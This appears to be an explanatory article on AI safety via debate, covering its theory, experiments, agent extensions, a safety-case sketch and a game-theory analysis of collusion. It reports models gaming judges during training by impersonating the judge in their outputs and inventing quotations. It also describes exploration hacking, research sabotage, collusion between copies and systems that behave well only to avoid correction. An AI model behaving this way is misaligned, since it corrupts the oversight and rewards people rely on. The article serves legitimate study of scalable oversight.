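# AI safety debate beyond two opponents answering a question

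## What is debate, and which of its assumptions can be changed?

AI safety via debate is a proposed way to train AI systems to answer questions whose answers people cannot check. Two AI systems argue against each other before a judge, either a person or a weaker AI model, and training rewards the one the judge prefers. Irving, Christiano and Amodei introduced the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Most later research has kept their arrangement of two debaters, one judge, and a rule that one side's gain is the other's loss.

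Debate is one of several methods, known as scalable oversight, for reliably supervising an AI system that is more capable than its supervisor. These methods are needed because of how developers now train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, and training shifts the model towards answers that earn high ratings. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues pointed out in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) that if the raters cannot tell true answers from false ones, the model learns to sound truthful without necessarily being so. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, in *Writeup*, their account of debate experiments at OpenAI in late 2019, compared this to paying a physicist according to how good the answers look to a layperson, which rewards lazy and incorrect answers. Debate is like also paying a second physicist for finding faults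 in the first one's answers.

### The 2018 game

The simplest version has five steps:

1. Both debaters receive a question.
2. Each debater states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the whole exchange and decides which debater wins.
5. The game is zero-sum, and each debater tries to maximise its own probability of winning.

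The judge also needs an instruction, and Irving and colleagues suggested "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The argument is used for training, so once training is over, a user can ask the system a question and stop at the second step, the answer.

"AI safety via debate" gives the example of two debaters, Alice and Bob, answering the question of where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska. The judge can't tell whether a better destination exists, but Bob has a reason to supply one, and he answers Bali. Bali is warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice replies that the judge's passport will not arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The exchange continues until one debater can't find another statement that would change the judge's mind, and resigns. It matters that the debaters choose when to stop, because a judge who stopped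 as soon as the answer seemed obvious would have chosen Bali having forgotten about the passport, or rejected it one move later without knowing about the expedited service.

The debate can be short because it follows a single line of argument through a very large tree of possible ones. Most of what bears on the question never comes up, such as Bali's nicer beaches or Alaska's pleasant summers. Debaters also can't change their answers. If Alice responds to Bali by switching to Hawaii, she loses, because Bali was a sufficient reply to Alaska. Irving and colleagues admitted that this rule is unnatural, since people in ordinary conversation change their minds all the time. But they were interested in the end state of training, when both debaters already know the best arguments available and have nothing left to learn from each other.

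### Why lying should lose

The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie," which Irving and colleagues called central. They treated it as an empirical claim, which might hold for some questions and judges but not others.

The zero-sum rule is meant to ensure that someone refutes a debater's errors. In a zero-sum game the players' rewards always add to zero, so a win for Alice is an equal loss for Bob. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, used an equivalent rule. They asked a model judge for its verdict eight times, and if six of the eight verdicts went to Alice, she received 0.75 and Bob received 0.25. (These rewards add to one instead of zero, but this doesn't change how the players should play.) Under either rule Bob can raise his reward only by lowering Alice's, so he has a reason to expose any error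 of hers that the judge will recognise.

The players' behavior depends on the equilibria of the game. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. Suppose that both debaters lie, and that lies are easier to refute than to sustain. Either debater could then do better by switching to the true answer and attacking the other's false one, so mutual lying is not an equilibrium. Irving and colleagues hoped that in every Nash equilibrium both debaters would try to tell the truth as convincingly as they could, but they had no proof of this for human judges. They also worried about whether training would stay at an honest equilibrium. If both debaters learned to be honest, they might stop encountering lies and lose the skill of catching them, and a debater that went back to lying would then win for a while.

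Irving and colleagues considered softening the rule by rewarding both debaters whenever both are honest, but thought this would make matters worse. The training process has no independent definition of honesty, so the debaters could collude to earn the joint reward by telling lies that agree with each other.

### What a limited judge can decide

Irving and colleagues used computational complexity theory, which sorts problems by the time and memory needed to solve them, to estimate how far debate might extend the range of problems a judge can settle. They replaced the human judge with an algorithm, H, that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Working alone, H can settle the problems in a class called P. If one AI system gives H a proposed solution to check, H can settle the problems in NP, whose correct solutions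 are quick to verify even when they are very hard to find. They compared this second case to ordinary reinforcement learning with one agent, where the agent may find solutions that no human could have found, but the human has to be able to recognise a good one.

Adding an opponent lets the judge decide harder questions. In a debate of two moves, Alice wins if there is some statement x such that, for every reply y that Bob could make, H still decides in her favour. Each extra move adds another "there is" or "for every" to that formula. If the number of moves can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate can solve any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Irving and colleagues stated this as a theorem, which assumes optimal play and a polynomial-time judge chosen for the problem. Computer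 scientists generally believe PSPACE is much larger than NP, though nobody has proved it.

In their example, the question is how many primes lie below some enormous number. The judge can test any one number but not all of them. Alice states the total and the count for the lower half of the range, which fixes her count for the upper half. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must be wrong too, and Bob names that half. Alice splits it in the same way, and they repeat the process until a single number is left for the judge to test.

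Suppose Alice claims that there are seven primes from 0 to 15, when there are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). She says that four are below 8, which is true, so she must also claim that three are from 8 to 15, where there are only two. Bob challenges the upper half. Alice then claims one prime from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15, and Bob challenges the second range. She claims one prime in the pair 12 and 13 and one in the pair 14 and 15, and Bob challenges the second pair. Alice now has to say which of 14 and 15 is prime. The judge checks the number she picks, finds that it isn't prime, and Bob wins. The judge has only had to do some addition and one primality test. If Alice had told the truth from the start, Bob would have had no false half to challenge. The same procedure takes about a hundred rounds for numbers up to 100 binary digits long, of which there are 2 to the power of 100.

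The theorem assumes that the judge is an algorithm that never misapplies its own rule and that both debaters play optimally. Irving and colleagues called the whole comparison an analogy because of these two assumptions. People, unlike the algorithm, tend to accept arguments whose conclusions they already believe. OpenAI's announcement of the paper, also titled *AI safety via debate* (2018), acknowledged that OpenAI had no theoretical guarantee that training would arrive at optimal play. The prime-number example also depends on Bob always knowing which half is false. Barnes and colleagues found that an honest debater may not know this, because a dishonest debater can make a very large argument with a small flaw that the opponent knows exists but can't locate. Under their rules at the time, an argument counted as correct if the opponent couldn't point to a flaw in it.

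### How experiments score a debate

To test the central claim, experimenters need questions whose answers they know and the judge does not. They usually measure judge accuracy, the share of questions on which the judge picks the correct answer after the debate. To see whether debate helps, they compare this with the accuracy of the same kind of judge working unaided. Irving and colleagues made this comparison in a first, very simple experiment with pictures of handwritten digits. Their judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of each picture. It identified 59.4 percent of the digits when the pixels were chosen at random. When an honest debater and a liar each named a digit and then took turns choosing the pixels, accuracy rose to 88.9 percent. When the liar could change its claim during the game, accuracy was 74.4 percent.

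Michael and colleagues added a second comparison, which they called consultancy. The judge questions a single expert who faces no opponent, and a coin toss decides whether that expert must argue for the right answer or the wrong one. They meant it as a worst case of RLHF. A judge who always accepted the consultant's answer would be right half the time. In their experiment, members of a university debating team argued about short stories that the judges had not read. Judges reached 84 percent accuracy after debates and 74 percent after consultancies. With GPT-4 in place of the human debaters, accuracy was the same under both protocols.

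Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, ran a similar test with stronger model debaters. Human judges were right 60 percent of the time unaided, 78 percent after consultancy and 88 percent after debate. Model judges scored 48, 54 and 76 percent in the same conditions. More persuasive debaters made judges more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made them less accurate. This contrast is some of the best evidence for the central claim. The setting was favourable, though, because debaters could quote the story hidden from the judge and software confirmed each quotation, so a dishonest debater could not pass off an invented quotation as real.

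Debate helps less when the judge can see everything the debaters see. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested it on nine tasks in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, and most of the tasks hid nothing from the judge. Debate beat consultancy on all nine, but on tasks with no hidden information it gave little or no advantage over a judge working alone. They also warned that consultancy is probably a weak baseline, because the consultant defends a false answer half the time. In a fairer version, open consultancy, the consultant chooses which answer to defend. Judges then found it equally convincing whether it had chosen the right answer or a wrong one. Adding an opponent made judges a little worse at accepting right choices but much better at rejecting wrong ones, which is important if the verdict will be used as a reward.

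Some of this benefit may come from hearing a second speaker rather than from the argument between the two. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) includes a baseline called double consultancy, in which the judge hears two consultants who never answer each other. This baseline closed most of the gap between debate and ordinary consultancy. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) let one model propose a solution to a programming or logic problem and a critic either agree or disagree with it. The critic helped the judge in three of five pairings of models, the three in which it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. Its opening statement accounted for nearly all the improvement, and further rounds of rebuttal added nothing measurable. Five pairings are too few to establish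 a rule, but the result gives reason to ask how much of debate's benefit during judging depends on a contest.

The 2018 proposal was to use debate in training, and the 2026 experiment by Kenton and colleagues is the most direct test of this so far. They trained a model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as judge. Without an opponent, the model soon learned to persuade the judge to accept wrong solutions, so its reward rose while its accuracy fell. With a critic competing for the same reward, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and the model's best accuracy was about two percentage points higher. But the critic could also exploit the judge. In early runs, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate until the researchers imposed word limits.

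Results also depend on who is judging. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports that debates about COVID-19 raised people's accuracy from 63.2 to 70.1 percent, while consultancy lowered it slightly. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested claims about little-known technologies. Debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 percent, and consultancy gave no gain. A coin toss would score 50 percent on those questions, so debate corrected some false beliefs but still left many judges wrong. Results for model judges were mixed. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4 dropped from 85.3 to 79.0 percent, though that drop was just short of statistical significance.

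### Hubinger's version

A training method has to deliver more than accuracy in experiments. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) compares debate with ten other proposals on four criteria. Outer alignment is whether people would like the result if a model really did pursue the training objective. Inner alignment is whether the trained model does pursue that objective, rather than some other goal that happened to produce good behaviour during training. Training competitiveness is whether a team with a reasonable lead over its rivals could use the method without losing that lead. Performance competitiveness is whether the finished system can do the work that people want from advanced AI.

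Hubinger cautioned that he was describing the version of each proposal he had selected, which its inventors might describe differently. His version of debate trains a model, Alice, to win against a copy of itself, Bob, before a human judge, and gives both two additional abilities.

One is cross-examination, which he took from Barnes and colleagues. Their early debates had failed even with intelligent and motivated judges, partly because dishonest debaters exploited vague words. One of their questions was whether the water level in a glass changes when a floating ice cube with an air bubble inside it melts. A debater who has called the ice "lighter" might later claim to have meant its weight or its density, whichever suits the argument. Under cross-examination, the opponent can question a copy of that debater from earlier in the debate and show the judge the answer. The copy does not know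 what has happened since, so a dishonest debater must either fix its meaning in advance, which exposes the flaw to attack, or risk contradicting itself. In the complexity analogy, cross-examination raises debate from PSPACE to NEXP, the class of problems whose solutions an algorithm can verify in exponential time.

The other power is access to transparency tools, which are techniques for inspecting a model's internals. Alice can examine an earlier copy of Bob, and if she finds signs of deceptive reasoning, she can present them to the judge and win. Hubinger included the tools to help with inner alignment, because a judge who sees only arguments cannot tell why a debater makes them.

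Hubinger was uncertain on most of his criteria. Outer alignment depends on whether honest and helpful advice is the strategy most likely to win, and he thought it might not be where some false positions are easier to defend than true ones. On inner alignment, he saw that it would be hard to train deception out of the model altogether, because his second debater has to defend the second-best answer and so must argue for things it does not believe. (In the 2018 game both debaters may give the same answer, so neither has to lie.) For training competitiveness, he pointed to the success of self-play in games such as Go, where a system learns by playing against copies of itself. But a debate needs a human judge, so it yields far less data. He considered the NEXP result a strong theoretical argument for performance competitiveness, but noted that it assumes arbitrarily strong debaters and might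 mean very little in practice. Despite its additions, his proposal is still a two-player game, which he described as zero-sum.

### What can change

The 2018 design fixes four things that a designer could set differently, including the task and the number of participants. Irving and colleagues began with questions that have short answers, but they also sketched debates about a robot's next action or a hundred-page report. To vary the participants, they suggested taking a majority vote among several judges, or bringing in a new pair of debaters at every step so that no debater has to defend an earlier one's mistake.

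A small change to the rewards would be for the judge to award points on a scale instead of declaring a winner. The game would stay zero-sum, but a losing debater would have less reason to gamble on a wild argument. A larger change, rewarding both debaters for reaching the truth together, would remove the conflict on which the original argument depends. Finally, the roles can change, so that the second participant no longer argues the opposite case. Hubinger made two proposals of this kind in 2020. One combines debate with amplification, which trains a model to match a human who can consult copies of that model. The other, market making, replaces the second debater with a model that predicts what the human will end up believing.

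## Can debate train systems that act or write at length?

A judge can quickly compare two one-word answers, such as the names of holiday destinations. Much of the work that people want from AI systems is longer and may involve reading thousands of pages, writing a detailed report, or taking hundreds of actions in a row. Irving and colleagues listed five extensions of the basic game that would bring it closer to such tasks: larger questions, larger answers, learned judges, actions in an environment, and memory across debates. They tried only the first, in their experiment with handwritten digits, and left the rest to later research.

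### Questions and answers too long to read

Some questions come with more material than a judge could look at. Irving and colleagues gave the examples of deciding whether a ten-gigapixel picture of the sky supports cosmic inflation and finding the best article about cats on the internet. In their extension of debate, the debaters study all the material and show the judge small pieces of it, such as one region of the picture or part of a web page.

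This only works if the debaters can't fake the pieces. If two debaters disagree about whether a coin landed heads, and neither can show the judge the coin, arguing won't settle the matter. In the experiment by Khan and colleagues, software that checked quotations met this condition for written text. A debater can still mislead the judge by carefully selecting real evidence. In the digit experiment, liars found it particularly easy to persuade the judge that a 5 was an 8. Irving and colleagues thought this was probably because debaters could reveal only the lit pixels of the image. An honest debater couldn't show the judge a dark spot where an 8 would have had a line.

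A small amount of checkable evidence can deter lying across a long series of claims, so the judge may not need to see much. Irving and colleagues also built a website where two people debate whether a photograph hidden from the judge shows a cat or a dog, and each can reveal a single pixel. Alice can say that a certain pixel is green without revealing it. If this is false, Bob can win by revealing that pixel, so if he doesn't, he has in effect admitted that she is right. Irving and colleagues found it extremely difficult to lie in informal play, but they didn't run a formal experiment.

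Debate can handle long answers in a similar way. Suppose the task is to write a hundred-page summary of the effectiveness of quantitative easing. Each debater commits to a full answer at the start, and then both reveal short passages from either answer. If one debater's answer would be harmful to act on, the other can also warn the judge while most of it is still hidden.

The drawback is that the judge has to evaluate a hundred pages from a few extracts. This is reasonable for a proof, since one false step invalidates it. It is less reasonable for a report that weighs many pieces of evidence, because any long report will contain some mistakes and most of them won't matter. Irving and colleagues suggested that debaters state how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater has overstated their confidence in it. A debater could also summarise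 the evidence and let the opponent challenge any part of the summary. The researchers said this works perfectly when the considerations simply add up, but weren't sure it gives the right result otherwise.

The debate may also become too long to follow. Irving and colleagues imagined a debate of a hundred statements whose judge can understand only three consecutive statements at a time. In theory, debate with such a judge can still solve every problem in PSPACE, but Irving and colleagues suspected that real people would make more mistakes under this restriction.

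### Replacing the human judge with a model

Training a model takes more debates than people have time to judge. Irving and colleagues proposed having people judge some of the debates, training a second model to predict their verdicts, and letting that model judge most of the rest. If judging a debate is easier than taking part in one, the judge model can be less capable than the debaters and can learn from less data. Researchers can check the judge model by comparing its verdict on a debate with a person's. Irving and colleagues still thought debate might struggle to compete with AI systems that train entirely in simulated environments and need no human input.

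A learned judge also gives debaters something new to exploit, because it might agree with people about ordinary debates but misjudge the unusual ones that training produces. When Kenton and colleagues trained a model on mathematics problems without an opponent, it began to insert comments into its solutions that impersonated the judge or a critic. These comments appeared in about 90 percent of solutions by the time training was 30 percent complete, and in nearly all of them by 60 percent. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. This is only indirect evidence about learned judges, because the judge was an existing language model that the researchers had not trained to imitate people.

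Adding a critic to the training stopped the impersonation. But when Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting it to fewer than fifty words, the critic learned to bluff by inventing quotations from the solution and falsely claiming that the solver had misread the question. Letting the solver reply to the critic raised accuracy almost to the level reached with the stronger judge, but it did not make the debates more honest or civil. The solver started to use capital letters and accusations in its replies.

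People and models may also respond differently to the same debate. Carro and colleagues got mixed results with model judges, so they warned against relying on fully automated training where the stakes are high. Their model judges were not trained to predict human verdicts, however, and a judge trained to do so might do better.

### One debate for every action

A robot can't state all its actions in advance, because what it should do next depends on what happened after its last action. Irving and colleagues proposed holding a separate debate about each action. As with question answering, the system needs the debates only during training.

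A task with 500 actions needs 500 debates, which makes a learned judge hard to avoid. It may also be difficult to tell whether a single action was good. Irving and colleagues raised this problem for a different version of debate, in which the judge evaluates every statement separately. They noted that an amateur can easily see who won a game of Go but can't easily tell which moves were mistakes. Similarly, an agent's edit to a file at step 40 of a task might break something at step 400, so the debaters have to argue about what the edit will lead to before the judge can evaluate it.

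The last extension lets debaters use what they remember from earlier debates. Irving and colleagues argued that this wouldn't change optimal play, because in a repeated zero-sum game a debater does at least as well by treating each debate as a separate contest. If Alice deliberately loses one debate in the hope of being repaid later, Bob gains exactly what she loses and has no reason to repay her. This argument would no longer hold if the game weren't zero-sum and both debaters could gain by exchanging favours.

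### Why random events are hard to debate

Arguing about the consequences of an action means arguing about a process that unfolds over time. Debate can handle some of these arguments efficiently, using the same halving procedure as in the prime-counting example. Suppose Alice claims to know the state of a simulation after 1,000 steps. She also has to give its state after 500 steps. If her final answer is wrong, she has made a mistake in the first half or the second, and Bob says which. She then gives the state at the midpoint of that half, and they continue. After about ten rounds they disagree about a single step, which the judge can check using the rules of the simulation.

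Irving and colleagues pointed out that this works only if the simulation is deterministic, meaning that each state determines the next. If every step includes random noise, Alice can choose the noise that suits her, so each step will look plausible on its own even if the whole sequence is extremely unlikely.

A series of coin tosses shows the problem. Alice claims that 1,000 tosses of a fair coin will all come up heads. Bob challenges the second half of the tosses, then half of those, and so on until one toss is left. Alice says it will come up heads, and the judge has to agree that this is possible. Bob has found no false step because the claim is absurd only as a whole, with a probability of 1 in 2^1000.

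In this case Bob could point out that a fair coin should produce about 500 heads. Irving and colleagues accepted that an honest debater can sometimes find a measurement like this, one that changes implausibly over the sequence, but they didn't believe that such a measurement always exists. An agent's plan might depend on a dozen decisions by other people, each of which could reasonably go the way Alice says.

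Irving and colleagues considered two other remedies. The judge could make the simulation deterministic again by fixing the random numbers in advance as part of the question. The debaters would then have to learn exactly what follows from those numbers, and in a chaotic environment they probably couldn't. Alternatively, Bob could describe a second sequence of events that is just as plausible as Alice's but leads to a different decision, which would show the judge that one sequence can't settle the question. However, a dishonest debater could use the same tactic against a typical sequence. Irving and colleagues left the problem open. Elasky and colleagues mention that later theoretical versions of debate address random systems, but they did not test them.

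Statistics cause a milder form of the same problem. To dispute the average of a million numbers, the debaters have to halve the data about twenty times to reach a single number. They also have to describe each subset in a way the judge can understand.

### Debate as a reward for any output

The five extensions keep the original setup, in which the debaters also answer the question. Rohin Shah, who worked on the mathematics experiment by Kenton and colleagues, has informally described debate more broadly, as a family of procedures for training an AI system on any task where it receives an input and produces an output. The output could be an answer, a chatbot's reply or an agent's action.

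One such procedure goes as follows:

1. The system produces two candidate outputs for the same input.
2. Two AI debaters, usually copies of one model, each defend one of the candidates before a judge.
3. The winning debater receives a reward of +1 and the losing debater −1.
4. The developer records that the winning output is better than the losing one, and uses this preference to train the system on the original task.

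The debate therefore trains the debaters to argue and gives the original system feedback on which of its outputs was better. Shah wants a reward that the AI system can't obtain by fooling its supervisor. He recognised that a system trained on a good reward could still learn the wrong lesson from it and behave badly in new situations.

Shah accepted the objection that, under this procedure, a debater who has to defend an assigned output has no incentive to say honestly which output is better. The procedure therefore relies on the hope that two opposed advocates will bring out enough relevant information for the judge to choose correctly. Letting the first debater choose which output to defend, and giving the other to its opponent, could restore some of the incentive to be honest.

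In *AI safety via market making* (Hubinger, 2020), Hubinger proposed replacing the second debater with a predictor. He wrote that debate and market making both produce a question-answering system, not a fully general agent. He didn't think this was necessarily a serious limitation, because such a system would be enough if the main uses of advanced AI are intellectual, such as advising chief executives or helping AI researchers. It would fall short mainly for jobs like fine motor control.

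The two views differ less than they seem to, since a language model acts by writing text. "Which command should run next?" is a question, and a program that automatically runs each reply turns the question-answerer into an agent. The difference is that nobody reads the answer before it takes effect. Hubinger's example of helping AI researchers also covers more than advice, because much of their work is running experiments, which a system that can only answer questions would leave to people.

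### What the experiments cover

Elasky and colleagues tested whether debate between a proposer and a critic could supply accurate rewards for generated work. One model played both roles, and a weaker model judged whether each solution was correct. The tasks were 976 competitive programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, where the solver must work out a rule and produce the exact grid it implies. Tests or answer keys showed whether a solution was actually correct, but the judge didn't see them.

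Their main baseline was open consultancy, with no critic. They scored judges by macro-F1, which measures separately how well a judge identifies correct and incorrect solutions, counting both missed cases and false alarms, and then averages the two scores. Under plain accuracy, a judge who approved everything would have scored well whenever most solutions were correct.

| Task | Proposer and critic | Judge | Solved by proposer alone | Solved by judge alone | Change in macro-F1 with debate |
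|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 points |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 (not significant) |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 (not significant) |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 points |
| Puzzles | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 points |

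The first gain depended partly on the judge's instructions, and fell to 7.3 points when Elasky and colleagues used a simpler prompt. Replacing the critic with a second independent consultant produced no significant improvement, so the gain did not come from the critic's extra computation.

Where debate helped, it mostly made judges accept fewer wrong solutions. The rate at which they did so fell by between 7.3 and 10 points, while the rate at which they rejected correct solutions barely changed. Accepting fewer wrong solutions is the more valuable improvement for training, because rewarding a wrong solution reinforces bad reasoning, whereas failing to reward a correct one only withholds some encouragement.

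In the two pairings that failed, the critics judged no better than the judges did, and the judges also did less checking of their own. Among the correct verdicts that Elasky and colleagues reviewed, gpt-oss-20B had worked through the problem itself in 67 to 82 percent of cases without a critic but only 16 to 31 percent with one. Instead, it summarised what the critic had said. In the three successful pairings, judges did their own checking in at least 78 percent of cases, with or without a critic.

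These tasks all had a single output that the judge could see in full, and the researchers measured the accuracy of the rewards without training a model on those rewards. Elasky and colleagues hope that debate can eventually help with research ideas, experimental design and long-term planning by breaking a vague judgment into smaller claims that the judge can check. They call this a hypothesis that their results don't establish. The judge has to verify the critic's objections, so it matters a great deal whether an objection to a research plan is as easy to check as an input that makes a program fail.

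Kenton and colleagues did train a model on the verdicts, but only on mathematics problems with a definite final answer. Adding a critic closed a little under half of the gap between training without a critic and training on the true answers, which reached a best accuracy of 77.3 percent. Training with a critic was also slower. The researchers had to cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep training stable, and they used only half of each batch to teach the model to solve problems.

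Kenton and colleagues named long documents, the records of coding agents and open-ended research as tasks where supervisors most need a method like this, because there is no answer key. They haven't tested it on any of these tasks. The word limit that kept their critic under control could be a particular problem for long outputs, because a critic of a hundred-page report would have much more to explain. They tried limits of up to 150 words, and noted that these could prevent a critic from explaining a subtle error even in a mathematical solution.

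Few experiments, if any, have used debate to judge or train systems on long reports or multi-step agent tasks. The closest are the earlier studies showing that debaters can guide a judge through a short story that only the debaters have read. These studies support extending debate to large questions, but they don't show that a judge can evaluate a long answer or a long sequence of actions.

### A plan for an AI research agent

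The most detailed proposal for using debate on an agent comes from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines how an AI company might argue that an AI system doing its research won't sabotage that research, for example by faking results. A safety case lays out the claims and evidence that a system is safe to use for a given purpose. This one is a sketch because much of the evidence doesn't exist yet.

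They imagined two copies of the system. One answers researchers' questions and can't run code. The other works in a data centre with no outside connection. It receives a research question, runs experiments of its choice for perhaps twelve hours, and sends back something like a research paper, which might otherwise have taken a person one or two weeks. The company then resets the data centre. They limited the questions to AI research and excluded value judgments, on which they expected human judges to be less reliable.

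The plan uses debate at three points. The company first trains the system through debates until neither side can improve. Once the agent is at work, every action is debated, on a question such as whether it is the right next step for answering the research question. The company uses the results to retrain the agent at regular intervals. Finally, a version of the model trained as a checker debates the finished paper several times, and the company uses the paper only if it passes every time.

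To argue for safety, Buhl and colleagues would have to show that training has produced debaters that play close to the best possible strategy, that such debaters rarely give wrong answers, that the error rate stays low after deployment, and that the remaining errors can't together cause a disaster.

The first part could fail because of exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying certain strategies during training so that training can't reinforce them. For instance, a debater might never use a good counterargument that it wants to keep hidden from people. Buhl and colleagues suggest some ways to detect this, such as training the critic further against a fixed opponent to see whether the opponent's reward drops, but they say nobody yet knows how to rule it out.

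For the second part, they compared debate with an ideal procedure that would write out every possible argument and counterargument and ask a simulated human judge about every branch. This would take far too much computation to run. They assumed that the procedure would nearly always reach the truth, and that a debate along one branch would reach the same result. The first assumption would fail if the judges shared a systematic bias, and the second would fail if a debater could win with a false argument whose flaw neither side can find. To avoid such arguments, they relied on a new protocol in which one debater divides a claim into smaller claims and the other estimates how likely each one is. The protocol works only on questions where small changes in those estimates don't change the answer.

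Even if all of this succeeds, some errors will remain, so the plan covers only low-stakes settings. The term comes from Christiano. A setting is low-stakes if ρk is small compared with everything at stake, where ρ is the largest loss a single decision could cause and k is the delay before the next retraining. With a perfect training objective, the total loss over T decisions then grows no faster than ρk√T, so the average loss per decision shrinks towards zero. If debate training leaves an error rate of ε, Buhl and colleagues add a second term, ρεT, and the average loss can settle at around ρε. This is tolerable when ρ is small, but not when a single decision could be catastrophic.

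Buhl and colleagues made the same point by counting bad actions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent performs 2,000 actions in one run and gets one in a thousand wrong, so it makes about two errors. Sabotage is very unlikely if it would take twenty well-chosen bad actions to slip a false result past the checker, but the low error rate gives little protection if one would be enough. Buhl and colleagues treated every error as though a hostile system had chosen it for maximum effect.

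Without resetting the data centre, errors could accumulate from one run to the next. The authors worried that copies of the same system might still coordinate without communicating, because they reason alike. They also saw that an agent might mislead its users over a long period with technically true statements, which a debate about whether the paper contains false claims wouldn't catch.

UK AISI summarised the plan in terms of outer and inner alignment. Debate, if its assumptions hold, provides the right training objective, and continued training during deployment keeps the system close enough to that objective as long as individual mistakes do little harm. Continued training isn't enough in high-stakes settings, where retraining after the first serious mistake is too late. A system that behaved well in training only to avoid correction might need just one opportunity to cause serious harm.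 Buhl and colleagues suggested applying the training to candidate actions before the agent carries any of them out, so that errors could be caught in time. They were far from confident that this would work, and they didn't think current techniques could support a strong safety argument even in the low-stakes case.

Shah's related suggestion is to run a debate after deployment about any especially suspicious action. This amounts to asking one copy of an untrusted model to report on another, so it can prevent a catastrophe only if the reporting copy would expose the other rather than help it.

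## What goes wrong when debaters can gain together?

A debater is a useful check on its opponent only if it prefers exposing the opponent's mistakes to letting them pass. The zero-sum rule creates that preference because each debater loses whatever its opponent gains. Some changes that would improve a discussion between people, such as rewarding both sides for being honest, would let two AI debaters gain by not exposing each other's mistakes.

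### A bonus for honesty

Training AI systems to be as convincing as possible sounds a lot like training them to deceive. Irving and colleagues shared this worry, though they noted that systems trained alone by reinforcement learning already learn to fool their reward functions. They rejected a joint reward for honesty because nothing outside the debate tests whether debaters are honest. The reward would go to debaters who look honest, including two who tell consistent lies and don't attack each other.

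An invented game shows how large the bonus must be to do damage. Suppose the debaters, Alice and Bob, have both lied, each knows about the other's lie, and the judge will recognise either lie if someone points it out. A debater gains 1 for exposing the other's lie and loses 1 if their own is exposed. If neither exposes the other, the judge finds both honest and each receives a bonus B. The table gives Alice's reward first and Bob's second.

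| | Bob exposes Alice | Bob stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| Alice exposes Bob | 0, 0 | 1, −1 |
| Alice stays silent | −1, 1 | B, B |

If Bob stays silent, Alice gets 1 for exposing him and B for staying silent too. When B is 0, the game is zero-sum and she exposes him. When B is 0.5, both would be better off if both stayed silent, but each can do better by exposing a silent opponent, so they expose each other and get nothing. Once B reaches 1, neither gains by exposing a silent opponent, so mutual silence is a Nash equilibrium. Mutual exposure is still an equilibrium, because a debater who stays silent while the other exposes them loses 1, but both debaters get less from it than from mutual silence.

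The bonus also affects an honest debater. If only Bob has lied, Alice still gets 1 for exposing him and B for ignoring the lie, so any bonus above 1 gives her a reason to ignore it.

A smaller bonus is enough to keep debaters silent about a lie that is hard to explain to the judge. Suppose the judge believes a true accusation with probability p. The accuser gains 1 if believed and loses 1 otherwise, for an average gain of 2p − 1. If p is 75 percent, silence becomes stable at a bonus of 0.5.

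Repetition can also lower the threshold. As Irving and colleagues argued, repeating a zero-sum game doesn't change the best way to play it, because neither side has anything to offer the other. A bonus lets each debater offer its silence in return for the other's. Suppose another debate follows with probability δ, and after one betrayal the debaters expose each other in every later debate and get 0. Permanent silence is worth B/(1 − δ) to each debater and betrayal is worth 1, so silence is stable if B is at least 1 − δ. A bonus of 0.1 would be enough for debaters who care about future debates and have a 90 percent chance of meeting again.

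Giving the debaters better information wouldn't solve this. Irving and colleagues suggested letting each debater see the other's internal activations from earlier steps, which would make deliberate lies trivial to discover, though not necessarily to refute. But the debaters in this game already know about each other's lies and lack only a reason to report them.

The first debate experiment couldn't test for collusion, because Irving and colleagues assigned one player to be honest and the other to lie. In their 2026 experiment on mathematics problems, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues trained both the solver and the critic, but the two rewards always added up to one, so one player could gain only at the other's expense. A direct test would need to let both debaters lie and to vary the size of a bonus they share.

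### The opponent as a check

In 2020, Vojtěch Kovařík gave a fuller argument for opposed rewards, starting from a system with no opponent. He considered a powerful optimiser that can maximise any well-defined quantity. Someone turns it into an oracle, a system that only answers questions, by giving it a reward of 1 for an answer they like and 0 for one they don't. Kovařík assumed that people had already prevented the more obvious dangers, so the optimiser won't escape or seize control of its reward, and maximises only the reward for its answer.

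One remaining problem is that people find it hard to tell a good answer from an excellent one. If the oracle recommends pancakes for dinner, pancakes seem fine, but the person might have liked something else more. A more serious problem is that the oracle looks for answers that seem good to people, and some of those will have hidden flaws that would be disastrous in practice. This can happen even if the oracle isn't malicious, because its reward depends only on how good the answer seems.

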